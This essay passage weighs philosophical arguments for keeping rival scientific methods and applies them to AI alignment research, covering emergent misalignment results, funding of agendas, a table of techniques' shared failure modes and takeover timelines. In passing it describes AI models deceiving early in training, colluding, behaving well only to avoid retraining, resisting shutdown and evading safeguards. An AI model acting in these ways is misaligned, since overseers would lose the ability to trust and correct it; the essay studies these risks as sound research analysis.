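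For interpretability researchers, who study the internal processes that produce a model's behaviour, the finding is a clue about how a model is organised inside. Betley and colleagues cite work that found a "toxic persona" feature, an internal pattern that training on insecure code strengthens and that unrelated questions then activate. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on risky financial data raised a model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity in a direction they had associated with honesty in the original model, which lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. They concluded that the fine-tuning had not changed which internal direction corresponds to honesty.

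People who work on training methods ask which data and procedures cause emergent misalignment and how to prevent it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules but found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers the explanation that the general solution, being bad at everything, is more stable and efficient to learn than the narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning on optimistic opinions about AI returned misaligned models to their original levels of alignment. In a seminar, Soligo (2025) said that telling the model during training that it makes mistakes is a "surprisingly good mitigation".

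None of these people dispute what the experiment found, but they differ over what it is evidence for. Betley and colleagues present the result as a warning that narrow training can have dangerous side effects. Yudkowsky's first reaction, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment*, was that it was "*possibly* the best AI news of 2025 so far". These judgements are compatible because they concern different questions, but no single number could represent both. In the bandit model, the same result would have moved everyone's beliefs in the same direction.

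The frameworks would also score proposed solutions differently. Retraining that restores a model's original behaviour scores better on the rate of misaligned answers than an internal adjustment that leaves a fifth of answers misaligned. An interpretability researcher might still learn more from the adjustment, because it tests a claim about what changed inside the model. Yudkowsky and Soares's objections would apply to both, since neither shows what would drive a much more capable system. If separate groups had developed these solutions and then compared results, they could have agreed on every measurement and still disagreed about which group had succeeded.

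The anonymous referees whose reports *Nature* published in the paper's *Peer Review File* differed in a similar way over what makes a result important. One recommended acceptance, partly because the experiment might connect research on behaviour with concerns about models' internal goals. Another called the observations original "but of questionable significance" and asked for an analysis of the mechanism and for defences. Nobody can assign these referees to frameworks, and a few published statements cannot represent whole fields, especially when many researchers work across the boundaries.

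Predictions could provide a larger shared scale. Before releasing the result, the experimenters asked researchers who had not seen it to rate how surprising possible outcomes would be, and the actual outcome surprised those researchers. Yudkowsky also wrote that he would not have predicted it. Supporters of each framework could state in advance what they expect from such experiments, and everyone could score their predictions in the same way. This would test what the frameworks imply about existing models. Yudkowsky and Soares's main claims are about far more capable systems, so a framework could make the best predictions in most of these experiments and still be wrong about the problem that concerns them most.

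## Philosophical arguments for keeping several methods permanently

In the network models, disagreement is useful because it leads to a better consensus, and Kuhn also expected scientists with differing criteria to agree in the end. Other philosophers think that some subjects need several methods indefinitely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) distinguishes between explanations that compete until scientists identify the right one and explanations that coexist because each captures something the others leave out. Social and molecular epidemiologists, for example, both explain why some groups are healthier than others. Pluralists often compare such explanations to a road map and a geological map of the same region, which are both useful and cannot replace each other. Unlike these maps, some scientific models contradict each other, and pluralists disagree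 about why such models might last. Some think the world is too complex for a single account, while others point to researchers' differing interests, which could change.

### What people lose when they don't hear a rival

John Stuart Mill (1859), in *On Liberty*, argued that silencing an opinion does harm whether the opinion is true, false or partly true.

Mill argued that if a silenced opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct their mistake. He held that everyone is fallible and that people correct their errors through experience and discussion together, because few facts are clear without interpretation. A belief therefore deserves confidence only if others have been free to attack it. If the silenced opinion is false, people lose their understanding of why the accepted view is right. In one of Mill's examples, chemists do not understand their grounds for believing the oxygen theory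 until somebody shows why the phlogiston theory cannot be true. Mill thought that most often each opinion contains part of the truth, and the unpopular one supplies what the popular one omits.

Mill accepted that some disputes should end. He thought that in mathematics all the argument is on one side. He expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as knowledge improved, and called the narrowing of opinion "at once inevitable and indispensable". To replace the lost opposition, he wanted teachers to present the difficulties of a question as forcefully as a real opponent would. So a science could settle a question and still satisfy Mill, as long as its students learned the best case for the defeated theory. His argument for lasting diversity is strongest in politics and morals, where he thought opposing parties each defend something worth keeping.

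Missing links can do some of the same damage as censorship, since people cannot learn from an opinion they never hear. Mill thought people must hear opponents' arguments from those who believe them, not only from their own teachers. He also noticed that creeds begin to lose their force when their followers stop listening to and arguing with people of other creeds. Several sects then live side by side without gaining anything from each other. A field of disconnected schools could end up like this, diverse as a whole although each researcher meets only people who agree with them.

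### A failure that a rival theory brought to light

Mill was mainly concerned with how people judge the evidence they have. Feyerabend, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), argued that scientists who lack a rival theory may never obtain the decisive evidence at all. His example is Brownian motion, the endless jiggling of tiny particles suspended in a liquid. It conflicts with the second law of thermodynamics as nineteenth-century physicists understood it, because that law rules out a machine that draws heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turns all of it into work. The argument runs as follows:

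1. A Brownian particle does what the law forbids, because it keeps moving against the liquid's resistance and draws its energy only from the liquid's heat.
2. To show this directly, physicists would have to measure the particle's exact motion, the energy it spends on overcoming resistance, and the heat that the liquid gives up.
3. Nobody can make these measurements precisely enough.
4. The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules and contradicts the law, predicted something that physicists could measure.
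5. Physicists therefore needed a theory that contradicted the law in order to refute it.

Feyerabend concluded that scientists should test theories in sets, whose members all fit the known facts but contradict each other.

A rough calculation shows why direct measurement was hopeless. At room temperature, a particle's average energy of motion is about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Taking that much heat from a cubic millimetre of water would cool it by about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ °C. In 1905, Einstein used the kinetic theory to calculate how far a particle drifts, which is much easier to check. The average squared distance along any one direction after time t is

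kTt / (3πηr),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature, η the liquid's viscosity and r the particle's radius. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across should typically drift about seven thousandths of a millimetre through water in one minute, and twice as far in four. Jean Perrin confirmed Einstein's predictions between 1908 and 1911.

Laymon challenged this history in *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts* (1977). Sirtes and Oberheim explain in *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies* that Laymon relied on the physicist Gouy, who ruled out a series of outside causes for Brownian motion. Gouy concluded in 1888, 17 years before Einstein's paper, that the motion contradicted the second law of thermodynamics. If Gouy's work was enough to show the contradiction, physicists did not need a rival theory to see it.

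Feyerabend's defenders reply that this was not enough. Couvalis (1988), in *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion*, argues that nobody could have refuted the law without first confirming the remarkable predictions of some rival. However many causes Gouy excluded, the energy could have come from an undiscovered source, and X-rays, for example, were not discovered until 1895. Sirtes and Oberheim add that Gouy already believed in atoms. Most physicists who did not share that belief were unconvinced, and the most widely accepted explanation was still that small currents in the liquid pushed the particles. As late as 1904, the mathematician Henri Poincaré said that nothing yet proved the old principles would be overturned.

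This reply shows that the kinetic theory made the evidence decisive, but not that a rival theory was strictly necessary. Gouy's belief in atoms may explain his conclusion, but a physicist with no opinion about atoms could have run the same experiments. Ruling out more causes might eventually have persuaded everyone. Feyerabend's practical advice needs only the weaker claim that a rival theory can turn a familiar curiosity into a test of the accepted theory. One case cannot show how often accepted theories have failures of this kind.

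The case also supports temporary diversity better than permanent diversity. After Perrin's experiments, even committed opponents of atoms such as Wilhelm Ostwald accepted that they exist, and physicists restricted the classical theory to systems large enough for chance fluctuations not to matter. Feyerabend wanted scientists to develop alternatives at all times because nobody knows which accepted theory will be the next to show a hidden failure. This is a reason to always have some rival theory, but not to keep any particular one.

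Perrin's results changed minds because both sides learned of them and accepted that they mattered. Gouy's paper had already given believers in the classical theory a problem to solve, and some of them responded with their own experiments and explanations. If the two camps had worked in isolation, the kinetic theory might still have made its prediction, but believers in the classical theory would not have known that their theory had failed. A single person who understands both theories can also compare them, as the agents do in the Feyerabend-inspired model by Hallgren and colleagues.

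### Criticism from people with other assumptions

The philosopher Helen Longino argues that evidence alone does not settle which theory to accept, so scientists also rely on background assumptions, some of which reflect social values. Members of a research community who share an assumption rarely notice it, so criticism usually has to come from people who don't share it. A theory therefore becomes trustworthy by surviving criticism from several points of view.

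The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions that Longino sets for such a community. Its members must have places to publish criticism, must respond to it, must have publicly recognised standards for judging it, and must treat groups with different views as equal in authority.

Disconnected schools cannot criticise each other's assumptions, but connecting them does not guarantee that they will act on criticism. In the ulcer case, Palmer knew of the published warning about his stain but used the stain anyway, so the criticism failed at the second condition.

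Longino also gives a reason to keep several approaches permanently. In subjects as complex as human behaviour, researchers who study different causes may produce accounts that nobody can ever combine into one. If so, a community that chose a single approach would give up knowledge that only the others could provide.

### Tolerating rivals and learning from them

Hasok Chang's book *Is Water H₂O?* (2012) makes a more general case for cultivating several "systems of practice" (coherent ways of doing research) in every field. *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch, 2015) sets out Chang's argument, which starts from the premise that the world is inexhaustibly complex. Each system reveals only some aspects of it, so scientists learn most by maintaining several, even if the systems share no common standard.

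Chang divides the benefits into those of toleration, which come from having several systems, and those of interaction, which come from how the systems affect each other. The last column of the table describes what would happen if the groups had no links.

| Benefit | Type | What the community gains | If the groups are disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging bets | Toleration | Another line of research if one fails | Survives, but others must hear of a success before they can use it |
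| Dividing the subject | Toleration | Different tools for different problems, such as classical and quantum mechanics | Survives if the people who use the tools know both |
| Serving different aims | Toleration | Each system meets needs that others do not | Survives |
| Multiple satisfaction | Toleration | Several good accounts of the same thing, which Chang values in themselves | Survives |
| Integration | Interaction | Systems that people can use together | Lost |
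| Co-optation | Interaction | One system's results put to use in another, as when Lavoisier used Priestley's | Lost |
| Competition | Interaction | Improvement in response to a challenge | Lost |

In a later paper, *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism* (2024), Chang accepts that toleration works even if every group is dogmatic. Each can follow its own programme and ignore the rest, as long as none can suppress the others. Interaction requires more openness, because researchers must think other systems worth engaging with even if they believe their own is superior. Chang's is the most prominent recent defence of rival systems, and he considers interaction a higher form of pluralism than separation.

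Real scientists may not be so tolerant. In a doctoral thesis on evolutionary biology from about 1920 to 1950, including the work of Sewall Wright, Ross (2025) finds that different approaches met with friction and conflict. This is less of a problem for Feyerabend, who had mainly critical and even hostile exchanges in mind. But hostility can also end an exchange, as in O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations, where distrustful camps began to ignore each other's evidence.

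### When to give up on a method

A community that wants agreement can stop supporting rival methods once it has agreed, but pluralists seem to have no such stopping point. If any rival might one day expose a hidden failure, it is hard to see how bad results could ever justify abandoning one.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test for judging research programmes, which are series of theories that keep the same core assumptions and change the rest as problems arise. A programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions, some of which succeed. It is degenerating if the changes merely explain away facts that others have already found.

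Einstein's formula was a progressive success, but the phlogiston theory fared worse. In 1787, the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan held that hydrogen and oxygen, as they are now called, combine to form carbon dioxide. Henry Cavendish thought they formed water, and Kirwan suggested that they do so at high temperatures but form carbon dioxide at low ones. This was a new prediction, but he abandoned the phlogiston theory in 1791 because he knew of no clear experiment that showed carbon dioxide forming this way. By then, Lavoisier's group had translated Kirwan's book into French and answered it chapter by chapter.

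Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's test is useless without a time limit, because a degenerating programme may recover, and that any limit would be arbitrary. The wait can be long. About 40 years passed between Maxwell and Boltzmann's early work on the kinetic theory and Perrin's experiments, although the theory's success in explaining the behaviour of gases would have justified some patience. Lakatos accepted that a scientist may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, provided its record is public, but thought that journals and funders could refuse to support it. His test is therefore more useful for deciding what to fund than for deciding what an individual scientist should work on.

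Critics also worry that pluralism protects theories that should be abandoned. Chang became a pluralist partly because he could not convince himself that the phlogiston theory was simply wrong. Kusch argues that chemists at the time had strong reasons to prefer Lavoisier's theory, including reasons to trust the people who reported the results. He also denies that phlogiston chemists ever shared a single system that others could have preserved. Climate scepticism is a standard current example of dissent that harms a science.

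One reply uses Longino's conditions, under which dissenters who are entitled to a hearing must also answer criticism and accept public standards. A group that keeps repeating a refuted objection does not meet those conditions. The reply works only if the standards are firm enough to rule something out, and Ross argues that neither Longino nor Chang clearly separates pluralism from relativism. It also requires contact between schools. Isolation makes the problem of sheltered failures worse because an isolated school does not have to answer its critics.

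The remaining objection is that people and money are limited. If a method needs five researchers to make any progress, a field of twelve can support two methods, but dividing the field equally among three would leave each with four researchers, too few to make progress. Chang would distribute resources by democratic decision, which he considers imperfect but reasonable. This doesn't establish how many methods a field can support.

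One way to decide whether to keep funding a rival programme is to compare its annual cost with the value of what it might still reveal. Suppose a small group costs $1 million a year, and exposing a hidden failure in the accepted theory would be worth $200 million. The group is worth funding for another year if its chance of exposing such a failure in that year is above 0.5%. Nobody can measure that chance precisely, but the programme's record is evidence about it, and a long run of failed predictions should lower the estimate. Under this rule, a field can support rivals indefinitely, but any one of them can lose its funding if its estimated chance falls too low.

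A field can also preserve a method with less work than pursuing it would take. Chang, in *History and Philosophy of Science in the Service of Scientific Pluralism*, suggests that historical and philosophical work can revive abandoned alternatives, and Mill's teachers could preserve the arguments for a defeated theory with almost no effort. But neither would have replaced the decades of work on the kinetic theory that made Einstein's prediction possible.

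## When diversity of frameworks helps AI alignment research

AI alignment is a small field with many rival methods, and its funders have to decide how many to keep funding. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the latest edition of an annual survey, sorts the field's work into dozens of agendas. The table shows seven, with Arb's estimates of how many people work on each full-time.

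| Agenda | What its researchers try to do | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Train models, round after round, towards better outputs | More than 500 |
| Concept monitoring | Look inside a model for patterns that signal deception or planning | 50–100 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Have AI produce outputs that provably meet a formal safety specification | 10–100 |
| Control | Get useful work out of models that may be hostile, while preventing sabotage | 5–50 |
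| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety process would work if it had enough data and computing power | 5–10 |
| Scientist AI | Build systems that explain and predict but do not pursue goals | 1–10 |
| Agent foundations | Work out mathematically what agents and goals are | No estimate |

Arb's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and a commenter on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* reported that one entry listed work under invented titles, so small differences in the table mean little. But iterative alignment has more people working on it than the next five agendas combined, even using the highest estimates for those five.

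Some agendas start from opposite assumptions. In Arb's summary, iterative alignment relies on capabilities growing smoothly and on models struggling to deceive people at the first attempt. Control researchers assume that a model is already trying to get round its safeguards. Other agendas cover different parts of the same work. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement, distinguishes between defining a system's purpose, building it and checking that it works as specified. A field needs people on all three, so there are fewer rival answers than agendas.

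### Paying for variety

In 2017, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argued for a portfolio of approaches because nobody knew how people would build advanced AI. If teams worked from different assumptions, some of their effort would be wasted, but at least one team would be more likely to be right. In 2022, the company Conjecture ran an incubator, Refine, for people with unusual ideas, hoping they would start new research agendas instead of joining existing ones.

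Large funders now give similar reasons. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched a fund in 2025, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says the fund aims to "expand the scale and diversity of ideas and approaches". UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants in February 2026, after more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The fund had £27 million by then, or about £450,000 per project. One grant went to LawZero, the non-profit developing Scientist AI, and another to economists who study how rules and incentives could govern AI systems.

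OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to independent alignment research. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that if today's dominant methods don't scale as the company expects, "uncorrelated work" outside the big companies would become especially important. Kitcher's monarch similarly assigns some chemists to a less promising method in case the more promising one fails.

Researchers from different disciplines do not necessarily use different frameworks, since an economist and a computer scientist could both work on the same oversight method. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* favours areas that the institute thinks the field underrates, but AISI also acknowledged that many of its alignment questions concerned a single family of methods, scalable oversight and debate. The funding may not last, either. AISI promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but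 later wrote on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely that year. A single grant may be too short for the approaches that most need protection from early disappointment.

### A field that rewards easy problems

The alignment researcher John Wentworth had hoped that the field would acquire a shared paradigm, like Kuhn's mature sciences, and then progress much faster. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) calls that hope "basically dead". On this view, the many agendas are a sign of failure, because most researchers have chosen problems they can make progress on instead of problems that matter for survival.

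Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice tries to find out how to make a model reveal what it knows, even when the evidence people can see is misleading. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, produces some modest results, and keeps his funding. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems, and each year 20% of those working on hard problems and 80% of those working on easy ones continue. After two years, two people are left on the hard problems and 32 on the easy ones.

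Nobody in this example copies anybody else, so cutting the links between researchers would not save the hard problems from neglect, though longer grants might. Wentworth wants some separation for a different reason, which is that people working on hard problems need a community that rewards progress on them. He would recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD and have them form a community mostly separate from the current field. Alignment would then be modular rather than disconnected, because some links between the two communities would remain.

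One later reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible prioritisation of solvable problems, and that most work in many fields is poor while a few people still do good work. A more favourable reviewer found the account of the field's incentives insightful, but thought researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem. Another reply, in the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment*, pointed out that funders can hardly tell whom to support if good work shows no visible results for years. It also suggested that Einstein, who did his early work largely alone, might have progressed faster with better collaboration.

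Richard Ngo shares some of Wentworth's worry. Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) describes a "pragmatic alignment" paradigm that, in Ngo's view, helped the three leading companies advance AI capabilities in the name of safety. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* reports Ngo's view that science progresses by developing new concepts, and that the existing ones are more of a hindrance. If Wentworth and Ngo are right, the field has many agendas but too little variety in its concepts.

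The opposite view is that the field no longer needs a variety of frameworks. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and expected current strategies to be enough. If he is right, every researcher working on an unusual framework could be doing something more useful.

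### Six conditions

The models and experiments suggest that a mixture of frameworks is most likely to pay off when:

1. The options are hard to tell apart.
2. Data about them are scarce.
3. They fail independently.
4. The groups have some contact.
5. They can compare their results.
6. There is enough time.

Alignment meets the first of these. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus and attributes it to the pace of technological change. Expert opinion can also change substantially. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that only 10–20% of the work is done. Two alignment methods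 could also give similar results on today's models but very different results on later ones.

Whether data are scarce depends on which systems a method is for. Researchers can run experiments on current models within days, and Arb lists 17 papers and posts on emergent misalignment from the agenda's first year. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) observes that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. There are no direct data on systems far more capable than the people overseeing them. Variety is therefore most useful in preparing for systems that nobody can yet test, and least useful in making today's chatbots follow instructions, where everyone can soon adopt whatever works best.

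This scarcity of evidence also differs from the kind in Zollman's simulations, where anyone who tries an option learns something about it. Ten years of work on agent foundations might give no evidence about whether the theory would make a real system safe. In that case, researchers are more likely to give up for lack of any results, as Alice did, than to spread bad results too far.

### Techniques that fail together

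Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine how far alignment techniques share failure modes, which are conditions in which they might not work. Suppose a developer uses ten techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, and any one that works is enough to prevent disaster. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

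Partial correlation can also remove most of the benefit. Suppose each technique has a 10% chance of failing, which includes a 5% chance of some condition that defeats them all, and that they otherwise fail independently. A second technique cuts the risk of disaster from 10% to 5.3%. Eight more cut it only to 5.0%.

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques:

- **RLHF** (reinforcement learning from human feedback): people rate a model's outputs, and training favours the kinds they rate highly.
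- **RLAIF**: another AI does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong**: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.
- **Debate**: two AIs argue before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- **Representation engineering**: researchers find and change internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI**: developers build a system without goals of its own.
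- **Iterated amplification**: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AIs, then trains them on the combined result.

In their table, ✗ marks a condition that could defeat the technique, ✓ one that should not, and ? an unclear case.

| Technique | Developers won't pay for safety | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Models deceive early in training | AIs collude | Emergent misalignment | Judging is no easier than doing | Training generalises dangerously |
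|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| RLAIF | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | ✓ | ? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

RLHF fails when a model makes statements that people cannot check, or when it behaves well only to avoid retraining. Representation engineering is applied after a model has acquired its abilities, so a model that learned early to deceive might trick the researchers. Scientist AI has no goals and therefore no reason to deceive anyone, but it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for some time, which would tempt companies not to use it.

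The value of a mixed portfolio depends on how many conditions could defeat everything in it. These counts follow from the table:

| Techniques used together | Conditions that could defeat all of them |
|---|---|
| RLHF alone | 5 |
| RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong | 5 |
| RLHF and representation engineering | 2 |
| Debate and representation engineering | 1 |
| Scientist AI and representation engineering | 0 |

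Adding RLAIF and weak-to-strong training to RLHF covers no new failure condition, because all three depend on the same way of training models and on the assumption that judging work is easier than doing it. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, which together leave only dangerous generalisation uncovered. They think Scientist AI may need public money because private companies would fear falling behind.

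The zero in the last row offers limited reassurance, because conditions can occur together. If developers refuse to pay for Scientist AI, only representation engineering remains, and early deception could defeat it. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and in places they are more pessimistic in the text than in the table. They write that iterated amplification is vulnerable to deception and collusion, though the table marks it as safe from both, and that extreme capabilities are a failure mode for Scientist AI, though the table marks this as unclear. The table also shows only where a technique might fail, not how often.

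Even so, the analysis gives a reason to doubt that the field divides its effort well. Arb's largest group, with more than 500 people, works mainly on the kind of training that shares the most failure modes, while at most ten people work on Scientist AI. Ten more people would probably add more protection in the smaller group, if somebody would use what they built.

Techniques also have to be compatible to guard against each other's failures. Dung and Mai consider RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering easy to combine, but Scientist AI needs a different design, and nobody yet knows whether it can be combined with the others. A developer can keep an incompatible technique in reserve, but it helps only if people notice the current one failing in time to switch.

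### The same few models

Methods that seem different may also fail in the same way because researchers develop them on the same companies' models. OpenAI notes that some alignment research depends on access to the most advanced models and large amounts of computing power, which independent researchers often lack. If an unusual feature of those models makes a monitoring method, a steering method and a training method all look effective, all three will fail when the feature disappears. Researchers on one small agenda in Arb's survey start from this concern, arguing that methods for inspecting and steering models depend on AI keeping the same kind of hardware and mathematics, and may not transfer if later AI runs on something else.

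Using AI to supervise AI can also lead to shared failures, since a supervisor may miss the mistakes it would make itself. Arb's list of criticisms of such work includes *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel and colleagues. Frameworks that start from different models of intelligence, such as agent foundations, are less exposed to this problem.

Many agendas also address the same problem. The website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values and six that address an AI's incentive to resist shutdown or modification. Solving the first problem would not necessarily solve the second.

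Shared models have the advantage of making results comparable. If every group tested its method on a different model, nobody could tell whether a result came from the method or the model. A funder could get some of the benefits of both diversity and comparability by having groups develop methods on different models and then test all the methods on a common set.

### Contact and comparison

Alignment researchers who use different frameworks have some contact with each other. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a July meeting of nearly 200 people from leading AI companies, universities, governments and safety organisations, with talks on subjects from the geometry of a model's internals to national regulation. Arb also lists the findings of a pilot exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI worked together on alignment evaluation. People who attend the same workshop may not use each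 other's work, so the field could still be modular. But its groups have enough contact for a success in one to reach the others.

Recognising the success would be harder. The common theme of the Seoul talks was that AI safety needs reliable measurements and enforceable standards, which suggests that it does not have enough of them. Researchers can compare two ways of reducing harmful answers in the same model, but they have no accepted way of comparing either with a theorem about agents. Supporters of three frameworks accepted the emergent misalignment result but drew different lessons from it. For now, success is much easier to recognise in a mixture of techniques that researchers can test on existing models than in a mixture of whole frameworks.

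### Three years or fourteen

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. Most company leaders give dates closer to Christiano's. In Arb's survey, three large AI companies' dates for fully automated AI research range from mid-2027 to 2035.

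These are dates for different events, but either could end the period in which alignment research can still make a difference. Suppose Christiano's warning means an even chance that this period ends within three years, and Erdil's estimate means an even chance that it ends within fourteen. If the risk is the same every year, a project's chance of finishing in time is as follows:

| Years the project needs | Half the chance falls within 3 years | Half the chance falls within 14 years |
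|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 95% |
| 3 | 50% | 86% |
| 8 | 16% | 67% |
| 15 | 3% | 48% |

The right-hand column may be slightly too optimistic, because Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Suppose a funder can pay for ten more researchers. Adding them to an established method with 500 people would raise the chance of solving alignment by 0.2 percentage points. Adding them to a small framework that needs eight years would raise it by 1 point, but only if there is enough time. On the three-year view, the expected gain from the small framework is 0.16 points, slightly less than from the established method. On the fourteen-year view, it is 0.67 points, more than three times the gain from the established method.

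The three-year view is therefore a reason to avoid slow frameworks, but not to avoid variety. A small framework that needed only three years would still be worth 0.5 points. Nelson's advice to build several prototypes at once also applies best when delay is harmful. A developer in a hurry could still combine methods that fail in different conditions, such as RLHF and representation engineering. The groups should share results quickly, since the deadline rule leaves almost no time for the delays of a sparse network. The fourteen-year view leaves time for some groups to work mostly apart and compare results later.

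AI could change both columns by doing much of the research. Eight years of theory might then take one year, but AI that speeds up alignment work is also likely to speed up the development of more capable AI. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* judges that the field is not on track to finish in time, and its author is uncomfortable with leaving AI to align itself unsupervised.

A funder who cannot decide between the two views can give them equal weight. Putting ten more researchers on the small framework would then raise the chance of success by about 0.42 points on average, twice as much as putting them on the established method, because the framework gains so much if there turns out to be enough time. But if they would add only 0.4 points even with enough time, the average gain would be 0.17, and the funder should put them on the established method.
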